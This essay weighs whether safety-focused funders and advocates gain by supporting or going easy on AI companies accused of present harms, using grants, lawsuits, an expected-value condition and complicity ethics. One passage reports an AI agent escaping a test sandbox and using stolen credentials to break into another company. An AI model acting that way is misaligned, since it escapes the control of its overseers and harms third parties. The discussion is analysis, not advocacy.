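# Alliances between safety-focused actors and companies that cause near-term harm: what is traded, and whether the promise holds when it matters

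## The parties, what they exchange and what counts as a critical moment

Some people whose main goal is to prevent artificial intelligence from causing human extinction support the companies that build it, or at least avoid attacking them, even while those companies are accused of harming users and workers today. In return, they hope that when the danger becomes acute, a friendly company will slow down, let outsiders in or back a law that restrains it. This arrangement is a kind of alliance, and as with other alliances, the question is whether the ally will help when it would rather not.

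Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) documents an early case. The funder recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT but was then a non-profit that mostly did technical research. As part of the deal, the funder's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI had first approached the funder about money for safety research, and the funder responded with this proposal. OpenAI later listed Karnofsky among its directors, so he did take the seat.

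The funder wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", rather than on the money itself. It wanted a part in shaping policy and strategy if transformative AI (AI with very large effects on society) ever looked close. It thought that if this happened within twenty years, OpenAI would be fairly likely to have far more influence over events than groups that only work on reducing risk. The funder got a seat, a weekly visit and a chance to be heard, but it recorded no promise from OpenAI about what the company would do if transformative AI looked close. In 2017 the funder also had little present harm to overlook; that became part of the trade later, with products that millions of people use.

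### The terms

A safety-focused actor is a person, group or funder whose first priority is reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes the fear that AI systems could be capable enough to rival humanity for control and have goals that clash with human ones. The other party is a company that causes near-term harm, which is damage that its products or conduct do to identifiable people now, such as harm to minors, lost work or surveillance.

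An alliance is an explicit or tacit exchange in which each party supports something the other values more than it does. Many are tacit. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a 2022 blog essay from Astral Codex Ten, describes the habits that make up "a sort of alliance" between AI companies and people worried about AI. The companies pay for good safety teams and give them the newest models, and those people do not treat the companies the way environmental campaigners treat oil firms.

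The critical moment is when the promised help matters most and requires the company to give up the most. A company that publishes a safety paper in a quiet year helps, perhaps a good deal, but gives up little. Astral Codex Ten quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company DeepMind, imagining a pause in the push for performance as superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) gets close, so that researchers could analyse the systems in detail. That comes much closer to a critical moment, because he would be pausing when a lead over competitors was most valuable. A vote on a law that could halt a company's own model is also a critical moment if the company's support could decide the outcome.

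### What each side can give

The safety side's most obvious contribution is money. One example is the 2017 grant, and another is the $580 million raised early on by Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI safety researchers. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic's safety pitch persuaded rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities where worry about AI is common, to provide most of that $580 million.

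Talent may matter more. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, and by 2022 two of the largest AI safety teams worked inside DeepMind and OpenAI. People who supply labour can also use it as leverage against the company. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, after a backlash among OpenAI staff (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

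Safety advocates can also give companies public credit. When Open Philanthropy wrote that OpenAI's leadership "appears to be highly value-aligned with us", it lent the young organisation credibility among people who cared about the risk. Restraint in criticism is the easiest thing to give and the hardest to observe, because it consists of campaigns that nobody runs. Advocates can also bring votes to a legislative coalition, or withhold them from a bill that the companies want.

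In return, companies can offer access to models, internal evidence and decision-makers. Anthropic already works with evaluators who have access inside the company, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A company can go further and hand over a control right, which is a legal power to decide or veto. Karnofsky's board seat is a modest example, since one director among several can be outvoted.

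Pledges about a company's own conduct are more common. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a proposal for federal rules and described what his company was doing voluntarily. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait between finishing an advanced model and using it in research on later models, while the law Amodei wants would require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also moved the start of its next large training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their companies' recent voluntary pauses the same day. How close such acts come to a critical moment depends on how much the company gives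 up. The more a model would have contributed to research, the greater the sacrifice in waiting two weeks to use it.

Finally, a company can give political support for safety laws. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes Anthropic disagreeing with other large firms over a Massachusetts proposal to make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Money also goes from companies to safety-focused actors, not just the other way. Public First, a political group backed by Anthropic, gave another $3 million to a fund supporting Scott Wiener, a legislator whom Hashim and Irwin call a longtime AI safety advocate.

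The details of this kind of support need checking before it is counted as payment. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) summarises the company's draft federal bill, which would require safety testing, public reports and outside review, and would also override some state AI laws. Safety advocates who saw the leaked text thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Some were "viscerally angry", according to a quotation in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the company said it would revise the draft.

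Safety-focused actors give money, credit and years of their careers early, and cannot easily get them back. Companies also provide board seats or access to models early, though they may be able to end these. The pledges and political support that safety-focused actors care about most come due late.

### Four things that look like an alliance

A critic or regulator is captured when it comes to depend on the party it should check and loses its independence. Astral Codex Ten gives the American drug regulator as an example, saying that the biggest drug companies live comfortably with it and use its rules to crush smaller competitors. Unlike an ally, a captured critic can no longer walk away, or no longer wants to, but the two are hard to tell apart from outside. At the time of the 2017 grant, two OpenAI researchers, including Amodei, were technical advisers to the funder, Open Philanthropy. They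 lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties and planned yearly reviews, with a fuller one before any renewal. The ties do not prove capture, but they meant that a reader in 2017 had to take the funder's independence partly on trust.

Mere employment is simpler. Häggström mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took a year's leave from his university in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. The company owes such an employee a salary and decent conditions, but hiring someone does not by itself oblige the company to back a law five years later.

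In a one-off bargain, both sides deliver at the same time. Leicht's *The Devil You Know* urges such a deal between safety advocates and the "tech right", the technology investors and officials allied with American conservatives. The deal would combine federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, with frontier safety rules, which address catastrophic risk from the most capable models. If Congress put both in one statute, each side would get what it bargained for on the day the law passed.

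When two parties' interests naturally agree, they don't need to exchange anything, and a party that believes it has found such an agreement has less reason to ask for terms. Aircraft makers, for example, want to sell planes and also want them not to crash, since crashes ruin sales. Astral Codex Ten considers whether building AI and making it safe could fit together in the same way, but finds the idea only superficially plausible, because many in the safety camp think nobody yet knows how to align a very powerful system and that the best hope is therefore delay, which a company in a race does not want. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI did not fit neatly into either category. Open Philanthropy was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements" with OpenAI, though it expected that some might appear.

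### The harms that companies stand accused of

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these are eight separate suits in eight state courts, though news reports often treated them as one. Shared lawyers coordinate the suits, which contain long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not. They allege that ChatGPT helped with or failed to discourage violence and suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and fed delusions, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

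OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. The Associated Press article *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that every incident in the complaints may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards. The states doubt that the current product is any less dangerous, and the watchdog Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

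Besides the eight, Florida had sued OpenAI on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) presents the case as the first of its kind by a state. Oregon followed on 17 November, seeking at least $2.035 billion, although its attorney general told reporters that no specific incident in Oregon had led to the suit, according to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

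All of these are allegations, and *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) still described the October claims that way on 4 December. But OpenAI itself has announced that one of its agents escaped an isolated test environment in July 2026 and used stolen credentials to break into another AI company, Hugging Face. California sued over this in November, claiming that OpenAI's way of developing models is a public nuisance, which is for a judge to decide. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports the state's claim and OpenAI's answer that every major lab has met the same problem.

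OpenAI has drawn most of these suits, but complaints about chatbots and children extend to other companies. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to twelve companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, about chatbots having sexual conversations with minors. The only evidence that the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) ties to a named company comes from internal Meta documents, so being sent the letter is weak evidence about how the other eleven behaved.

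Harms to work, and harms from military use and data centers, seldom leave a transcript that a jury could read. To blame one company's model for a lost job, an economist has to estimate what would have happened without the model. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, list automation that deepens economic inequality and the large energy use of training and running models among the recognised kinds of AI harm. They also cite work that counts autonomous warfare and state surveillance as catastrophic risks, so military use is both a present harm and a future risk. Data centers have become an election issue. Hashim and Irwin report that a new fund set up to defend them spent $400,000 on a single candidate in South Carolina.

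### Whether the split is real

The October complaints are hard to classify as being about either present or existential harms because they address both. Idaho's lawyers wrote of lost loved ones and, in the same sentence, of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". The states' consumer-protection lawyers also make a demand one would expect from people worried about extinction. They want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless the company shows that those models are aligned with human values, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

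Several writers think the usual division is a caricature. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) object to its vocabulary. They argue that "near term" is inaccurate because bias and inequality will last, and that it can make people who care about these problems sound short-sighted. They say "long term" flatters the other camp and may also be inaccurate. Häggström would drop both terms because as late as 2021 forecasters put transformative AI decades away, but many now expect it in less than ten years.

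Bristow and colleagues find that the two most important disagreements are about how likely it is that anyone will build agents nobody can control, and whether to prioritize the greatest number of people, including future generations, or those who carry the heaviest burdens now. Yet both camps tend to think that technology companies do not take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same policies. Many people belong to neither camp.

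Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose defining AI safety as all research aimed at reducing harm from AI, with each project judged on its merits. They are proposing the concept they think would be best to have, and they concede that many researchers do not currently use it. *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more political argument that both kinds of harm come from power concentrated in and through AI, and that both would end if companies stopped building AI and people stopped deploying it.

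That is true of a complete stop, but much less helpful about anything short of one. A company can fix its product for teenagers while racing ahead with self-improving models, or postpone a training run and leave the teenagers' product as it is. Because these decisions are separate, a safety-focused actor can accept one in exchange for silence about the other, even if the two camps of the caricature do not exist.

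Critics also say that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Häggström, who sympathizes with the safety side, cites two preliminary studies that suggest otherwise. In one, attention and resources for AI ethics grew after the surge in publicity about extinction in 2023. In the other, an experiment, people who had first read about existential risk became more willing to act on present harms. He calls neither conclusive. Both studies also measure the effect of talking about existential risk, not the effect of staying quiet about present harms, which is what an ally does when its contribution is restraint.

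## The argument for giving support now in return for help later

A safety-focused actor who stays quiet about a company's harm to teenagers, or sends it money and researchers, needs a reason to think the company will repay this with something bigger. Written out, the usual reason has five premises:

1. The stakes of existential risk are far larger than those of the near-term harm.
2. The company may be pivotal later, meaning that its conduct at the critical moment may decide how things turn out.
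3. The company values support now.
4. Support now raises the chance that the company helps later.
5. No other use of that support does more good.

People mostly argue about the first premise because it seems to treat harm to a child as negligible, but the fourth and fifth premises are weaker.

### Gains from trade between people with different priorities

Two parties who want different things can both gain from a bargain. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who cares somewhat about global poverty. Paul gives a tenth of his income to the poor and thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither has changed their mind, but Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for the poor in return for a small inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles her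 effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

Ord calls a trade moral when differences in the parties' moral views make it possible. Each party only has to prefer the result, by its own standards, to what would have happened without a deal. He also includes mixed cases, in which one party gains morally and the other gains only in self-interest. For example, someone who objects to eating meat could pay strangers to give it up. A funder who pays an indifferent company to be careful is making a similar trade.

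A deal with a company that says it also fears extinction is closer to an example in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc 2025), an early draft by a political scientist. In 1987 the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. Two sides that both value a forest can still trade if one has more urgent uses for its land and money. Pelc adds that each party can easily offer whatever it is fairly indifferent about. This is a little uncomfortable for safety-focused actors, since the people most willing to trade away their objections to near-term harm will be those who minded it least.

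Legislators trade votes in this way. Ord describes an independent senator who holds the balance of power and votes for several of the government's major bills in exchange for the one policy the senator cares about most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bill A benefits legislator X by 10 and harms legislator Y by 3, while bill B benefits Y by 10 and harms X by 3. A third legislator, Z, opposes both, so each bill fails if all three vote by their own preferences. If X and Y vote for both bills, both pass, and X and Y each end up 7 ahead. But if each bill harms Z by 8, Z loses 16, and the three together are 2 worse off. Ord accepts that moral trade can harm outsiders, though he thinks it very unlikely to do so on balance if people of all views take part. In a deal between a funder and an AI company, the outsiders include teenagers who use chatbots, and they take no part in the trade.

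Vote trading also has the advantage of being faster than the AI alliance. Ord points out that the traders only have to trust each other until both have voted. A funder who pays an AI company in advance may have to wait years for the promised help.

The public is wary of vote trading among legislators. Pelc ran two survey experiments on about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 election and found large majorities open to moral trades, even over reproductive rights. But when he mentioned legislators' vote trading to make the idea seem normal, people became significantly less willing to trade. Their main practical worry was whether they could trust the other side, and people with strong views were less likely to agree to any deal.

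### When the trade pays

The five premises come down to one condition. The trade pays if

π × (p1 − p0) × V > h + a + f

On the left, π is the chance that the company is pivotal, p1 is the chance that it helps if the alliance exists, p0 is the chance that it helps without the alliance, and V is the value of the help. On the right, h is the near-term harm the support enables, a is the existential risk the support adds by making the company stronger, and f is the good the same support would have done in its best alternative use.

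All of these have to be in the same unit. Percentage points of existential risk work well for everything except h. To include h, somebody has to say how much harm to people now is as bad as a given rise in existential risk, which few people want to do.

In an invented example, a company's help would cut existential risk by 2 percentage points, there is a one in four chance that the company is pivotal, and the alliance raises its chance of helping by 10 percentage points. The expected benefit of the alliance is a reduction in risk of 0.25 × 0.10 × 2 = 0.05 percentage points. If strengthening the company adds 0.06 points of risk, the alliance raises existential risk overall, even if the near-term harm and the forgone alternative count for nothing. To break even, the alliance would have to raise the company's chance of helping by 12 points. Nobody can tell a rise of 10 points from a rise of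 12 in practice, so two careful people could disagree about whether the same alliance does good or harm.

The value of an alliance depends on how much it raises the probability that the company will help, not just on p1, the probability that the company helps as an ally. Suppose one company would help with 90% probability as an ally and 85% otherwise, and another with 30% as an ally and 10% otherwise. All else being equal, the alliance with the second company is worth four times as much, because it raises the probability of help by 20 percentage points rather than 5, even though that company probably won't help. The most trustworthy company may be a poor one to support, because it would have helped anyway.

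Ord calls this the problem of counterfactual trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul would not have given up meat without the deal, but Paul himself may not know, and contract law can't settle it. Ord thinks the problem is smallest when the deal is short, such as a year, and when the parties are friends or know each other's character. Safety-focused actors and AI companies often know each other well, but their bargains can run for a decade.

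Anthropic's postponed training run shows how hard p0 is to judge from outside. Any company would want to protect its model's weights from theft, so Anthropic might have delayed even without support from safety-focused actors.

Offering support in return for help can also worsen a company's incentives. Ord imagines someone who takes up eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Likewise, a company that expects credit for safety measures has a reason to hold back measures it was going to take anyway and present them later as concessions. The difference p1 − p0 can even be negative. If the company would have helped out of fear of public criticism, an ally who stops criticising it makes help less likely.

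### The premises under pressure

Critics of the first premise object that it lets a guess about the future outweigh a person who is suffering now. The reply is that the gain of 0.05 percentage points in the invented case, spread over about eight billion people, comes to four million expected deaths averted, before counting any future generations. Anyone who accepts the probabilities will find it hard to argue that h is that large. But the same arithmetic applies to a, where 0.06 points of added risk comes to 4.8 million expected deaths. High stakes can make h negligible by comparison, but they don't show whether the alliance lowers existential risk or raises it.

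Some people will also refuse the trade, however large V is. Ord notes that a trade can't require people to do something they believe is wrong regardless of the consequences. For some people, that includes keeping quiet about a product that harms children.

How large V could be depends on what the company does. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment. But he means a coordinated slowdown. If one company paused alone, its rivals could catch up, and much of the extra time might be lost.

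The second premise is that the company may be pivotal. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress and that others will find it hard to catch up. With two leaders rather than ten, each one's choices matter more. But leading the field doesn't guarantee that a company can decide what happens. When Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and DeepMind supported him, but President Trump rejected the idea. Alberto guesses that the slowdown won't happen.

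Others think the obstacles to coordination are smaller than they look. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complains that people who cheerfully try to design a safe superintelligence think it absurdly ambitious to get people to coordinate. In a separate blog post, Grace notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk, and asks what would stop them from agreeing to pause together.

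If she is right, those four are pivotal as a group, and a deal with one of them is worth much less than it seems. Suppose a pause needs all four, and each of the other three has an independent 50% chance of joining. Then, if one company agrees, the chance that all four will is only one in eight. The odds improve if one company's move leads the others to follow, which sometimes happens. When Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators a place inside the company, Altman soon announced that OpenAI would do the same.

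The third premise was easier to believe in 2017, when a $30 million grant could win a seat on OpenAI's board. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes Anthropic as winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. Such a company has little need for a charitable foundation's money. It may still want researchers who care about safety, and perhaps a good reputation among them, but it can earn goodwill from the public too. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after it stood up to the Pentagon. The more goodwill a company can earn from customers, the less it needs from safety advocates. Supporters therefore get the most in return when a company is small, which is also when nobody knows whether it will ever be pivotal.

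Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, disputes the fourth premise. He told Axios that all of the AI labs "succumb to the incentives" and called Anthropic the most striking case, because it had always talked so much about safety. If he is right, p1 and p0 are both low and close together, since what a company gains or loses at the critical moment will far outweigh any gratitude for past support. A defender can answer that support is an incentive too, because researchers who would quit over a broken promise give the company a reason to keep it. This works only if they really would quit, so the argument applies only to support that the giver can withdraw, which excludes a grant that has already been spent.

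An AI company might also reasonably doubt that its safety-focused allies will remain allies once they have the law they wanted. Many safety-focused actors judge acts by their consequences, and Ord remarks that under most theories of this kind, people should break a deal if nobody enforces it and their reputation would not suffer.

The fifth premise is the easiest to overlook because the alternatives are things nobody did. Grace lists many of them. People could try to persuade researchers, funders and chip makers to stop pushing AI forward, organise researchers who think their own work might kill everyone, or press for limits on the supply of computing power. They could also ally with people the companies are harming now.

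Defenders of the alliance can reply that the safety camp is large enough to do several things at once. This is true, so f should include only what the alliance rules out. For a funder with many millions to spend, one more grant to a company may rule out very little. But an advocate cannot both stay quiet about a company and campaign against it, so silence can have the highest f even though it seems the easiest thing to give.

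### Reasons for staying friendly with AI companies

The most influential case for friendliness toward AI companies is the blogger Scott Alexander's 2022 essay, which described "a sort of alliance" between them and people worried about AI. Grace summarizes his reasons as the risk of losing an arms race to less careful people, the difficulty of coordinating with the whole world, and the harm of turning on friends whose goodwill helps get safety taken seriously.

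Good relations with AI companies give safety advocates influence inside them. Alexander thought the companies might agree to stopgaps, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results, as well as supporting their safety teams. An open fight could end this cooperation. Safety work also needs AI researchers, most of whom were neutral or mildly friendly. Alexander worried that if safety advocates tried to stop AI research, these researchers might come to see them as Texas oilmen see environmentalists, and fewer would switch to working on safety.

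His fear of a worse leader is the most interesting reason, because it implies that slowing some AI companies could do harm by letting a worse one get ahead. A campaign to shame AI companies would mostly slow those that respond to shaming, which in 2022 he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He asked readers whether they would rather have OpenAI reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook in 2044, dates he said he had made up. Amodei makes a similar argument about countries, warning that declining to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers.

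This argument affects a, the net risk added by strengthening the company, which was 0.06 percentage points in the invented case. Suppose that figure left out the effect on a reckless rival. With support, the company has a 0.25 probability of being pivotal. Without support, that probability falls to 0.20, and the rival is pivotal with the remaining probability of 0.05. Even without an alliance, the company would help with probability 0.30 and the rival with probability 0.10. Shifting 0.05 of probability from the rival to the company therefore reduces risk by 0.05 × (0.30 − 0.10) × 2 = 0.02 percentage points. This lowers a to 0.04, so the alliance's gain of 0.05 now exceeds the added risk.

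This calculation holds only if the company is better than its rival and the support doesn't speed everyone up too much, and both are doubtful. Alexander counted OpenAI among the friendly companies, and four years later its agents broke into Hugging Face. That doesn't show that Facebook would have done better, but a ranking of companies by how much they care is unreliable over a decade. Alexander also thought that the founding of OpenAI, which people worried about AI had backed, had probably started a race with DeepMind. He conceded that the gap between the friendly company and the careless one might be thirty years rather than four, which would leave much more time to learn how to align these systems.

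Grace questions whether someone worse always steps in. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, without any explicit agreement, although she thinks it would make them more competitive. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. These cases show that restraint is possible even when it means giving up large benefits, though the vaccine ban may well have been a mistake. None of them involved several of the world's richest companies racing to build the same thing, so they are weak evidence of how likely restraint is here.

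She also suspects that some of the reluctance to slow AI has little to do with strategy. Opposing other people's projects is uncomfortable, and the work is fascinating. Someone who would lose friends by criticising a company has a motive to overestimate how much staying friendly with it achieves, and so to overestimate p1 − p0.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders argue, more boldly, that a careful company at the front can improve its rivals as well as itself. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the phrase means showing that responsible practices are possible and using something like market pressure to spread them, not hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

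Amodei's main example is recruiting. Thousands of people have accepted jobs at Anthropic, many of them because of some responsible practice. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in it. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If this works, an ally of Anthropic gets more than the condition above accounts for, because the support also raises the chance of help from companies that nobody has made a deal with.

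The evidence is mostly Amodei's own observations, and job candidates are an imperfect source. People who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is proud of, so rivals may learn more about how candidates behave in interviews than about what researchers want. OpenAI's quick promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is better evidence because it is public. But OpenAI made that promise soon after its agents had attacked another company, when it had plenty of other reasons to look careful.

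Other companies have followed much more slowly. Anthropic often cites its safety framework, which describes how it will handle dangerous capabilities, as an example of the race to the top. *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta published its own 17 months later. Publishing a framework is also a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

Amodei acknowledges the main difficulty. The race to the top works better for a leading company because it has more influence on the others, but being ahead also accelerates the field. In the condition, the lead that makes Anthropic's example more powerful also increases a. He thinks the company's record supports the strategy overall and says the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission.

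Critics reply that this amounts to running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices, and that rivals who copy the leader will copy both. If Anthropic's precautions would be enough to control a superintelligent system, getting every company to adopt them would justify much faster development, but if they fall far short, the race to the top speeds up development while bringing every company up to a standard that still fails. Amodei believes that powerful AI can be built safely and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Most of his critics don't share that confidence, which is why they disagree with him about racing.

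Amodei also says in a footnote that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. This helps the critics more than it helps him, because a company in second place could still have some influence on its competitors while speeding up AI development less. An ally who believes in the race to the top therefore still needs a separate reason to want Anthropic in the lead.

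Karpf accepts that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself, especially under the guidance of the company that is winning. Tegmark goes further and blames the companies for the race itself. He thinks it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. *Don’t rely on a race to the top* is less critical. It credits Anthropic with never claiming that the race to the top is enough, and argues that governments must also raise the minimum standard.

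This argument has some merit, because the race to the top has the same limitation that Alexander saw in a campaign of shame. It influences companies that want the approval of safety-minded researchers and customers, but has little effect on the others. A law can bind those other companies, but it would also bind Anthropic and OpenAI.

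## What the alliance costs other people and the ally's independence

Even if an AI company keeps its word and helps at the critical moment, the people its products hurt in the meantime never agreed to the deal. That harm may also have raised existential risk, and by then the safety-focused ally may depend on the company too much to judge it.

### People who never agreed to the trade

A company that sells a chatbot it knows to be dangerous for teenagers does harm. A funder who pays for the company's growth enables that harm, and a critic who says nothing tolerates it. Many people think that doing harm is worse than enabling it, and that enabling it is worse than tolerating it. On that view, silence is the least wrong kind of support an ally can give, and it also costs the least money.

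Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and Goodin, a philosopher, examined this kind of involvement in their book *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). The book starts from an experience of Lepora's, recounted in a review in *Ethics & International Affairs*. After she gave a health talk in a war-torn country, a young soldier asked her whether he should use condoms when he raped. She said yes, and later wondered whether her answer had made her complicit in any rapes he went on to commit.

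*On complicity and compromise* (2017), a later summary of the book of the same name, defines complicity as a secondary contribution to somebody else's wrong that helps or could help cause it. People who commit a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is fully responsible for it. Someone who overlooks a wrong without affecting it is less than complicit.

Tacit assent therefore may or may not count as contributing to a wrong. In Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a witness contributes if criminals commit another crime because they know the witness won't report them. Lepora and Goodin calculate blame by multiplying the badness of the wrong by the person's responsibility for their own part and by the size of that part, then adding something if the person shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who opens a vault at gunpoint contributes to a robbery but isn't responsible,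 so the blame is zero. A safety-focused ally who sincerely wants no teenager to come to harm avoids only the added blame for sharing the wrongdoer's purpose.

Two hypothetical groups show when an ally's silence prolongs harm. Alder has test results showing that a company's chatbot encourages some teenagers to hurt themselves. The company would fix the fault within a month if Alder published the results, but Alder has promised not to criticise the company and keeps quiet for a year. Birch has the same results and has made the same promise, but a regulator already has the results and will order the fix on a set date, whatever Birch does.

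Alder is complicit. The company can leave the fault unfixed because it knows that Alder, the only group able to expose it, won't, and Alder knows what harm the extra eleven months will do. If Alder had promised nothing and merely failed to publish, the teenagers would be no better off, but Alder would have allowed the harm rather than contributed to it, and the definition of complicity would fit less well.

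Birch looks innocent, if not admirable. But Lepora and Goodin also count contributions that would have mattered if events had gone differently, such as a second assassin waiting in case the first one misses. If the regulator might have backed down, Birch's results might have been the only remaining way to force a fix. Birch also has to explain why the company wanted its silence. A company has little reason to trade for a silence that changes nothing, so an ally that got something in return has some evidence that its silence mattered. The company may have overrated Birch, or may only have wanted its good name for recruiting, but an ally still can't easily claim that its restraint is valuable enough to trade and also makes no difference to anyone.

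The alliance between AI companies and safety-focused people is mostly a shared habit, which makes each member look like Birch. Suppose ten groups hold the results that show a fault, and the company will act only if three of them speak. If all ten stay silent, each can truthfully say that it would have achieved nothing by speaking alone, but their combined silence keeps the fault in place. All ten have made what Lepora and Goodin would call a potentially essential contribution. According to the review, Lepora and Goodin set the threshold for complicity low on purpose, so that people notice early that they have a choice to justify.

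An ally's public praise contributes more to the harm done to other people than silence does. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, fears that the word "safe" makes harmful systems look respectable. He imagines an AI system that rejects a job applicant for reasons correlated with race or gender. The system can pass as safe because it works as its makers intended, it has not been hacked, and the applicant may never find out why she was rejected. His evidence that talk of safety has already weakened regulation is thin, since he compares the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act with the wording of a 2023 press release. But the effect he fears is plausible, and an ally who vouches for a company contributes to it.

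None of this proves that the ally should refuse. Lepora and Goodin hold that complicity is wrong in itself but can still be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. Philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands. In a 1973 essay, *Political Action*, Michael Walzer imagined a decent candidate who can win an election only by promising school-building contracts to a corrupt local boss. Walzer hoped the candidate would make the deal, but thought he would be guilty for making it. People should want politicians who feel that guilt, because such politicians won't make these deals lightly.

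On this view, someone with dirty hands owes the injured an admission, and perhaps some repair. Walzer's candidate can confess after the election, but an ally whose contribution is silence can't say publicly what it has kept quiet about without ending the deal. While the deal lasts, the people harmed get neither an apology nor a warning.

A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, will answer that the harm to teenagers is already counted, as h, and that guilt and complicity add nothing to it. On this view, if the alliance still does more good than harm, it isn't wrong. A better version of this reply is that the teenagers gain too. In the invented case with a reckless rival, the alliance lowered existential risk by a net 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. If the catastrophe is extinction, every teenager's chance of dying in it falls by that much. So if the ally's silence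 raises a teenager's chance of dying because of a chatbot by less than 1 in 10,000, even a purely selfish teenager should accept the trade.

This is a serious answer, but it rests on an average. A teenager who is already suicidal may face a far greater danger from a faulty chatbot than 1 in 10,000, and would have good reason to refuse. The gain is also a small difference between two guesses, while the injuries happen to people who can be identified. The people who do the calculation don't suffer the harm, and may have friends or money at stake in the result. A consequentialist can accept all three points as reasons to require that the expected benefit exceed the expected harm by a wide margin before going ahead. Someone who thinks nobody may trade away another person's safety without asking won't consider a wide margin enough.

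### When present harm adds to existential risk

In the condition for a worthwhile trade, near-term harm and existential risk are separate quantities. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that near-term harm can increase existential risk. They use Ord's concept of an existential risk factor, something that wouldn't itself end humanity's prospects but makes a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push them to build or use nuclear and biological weapons.

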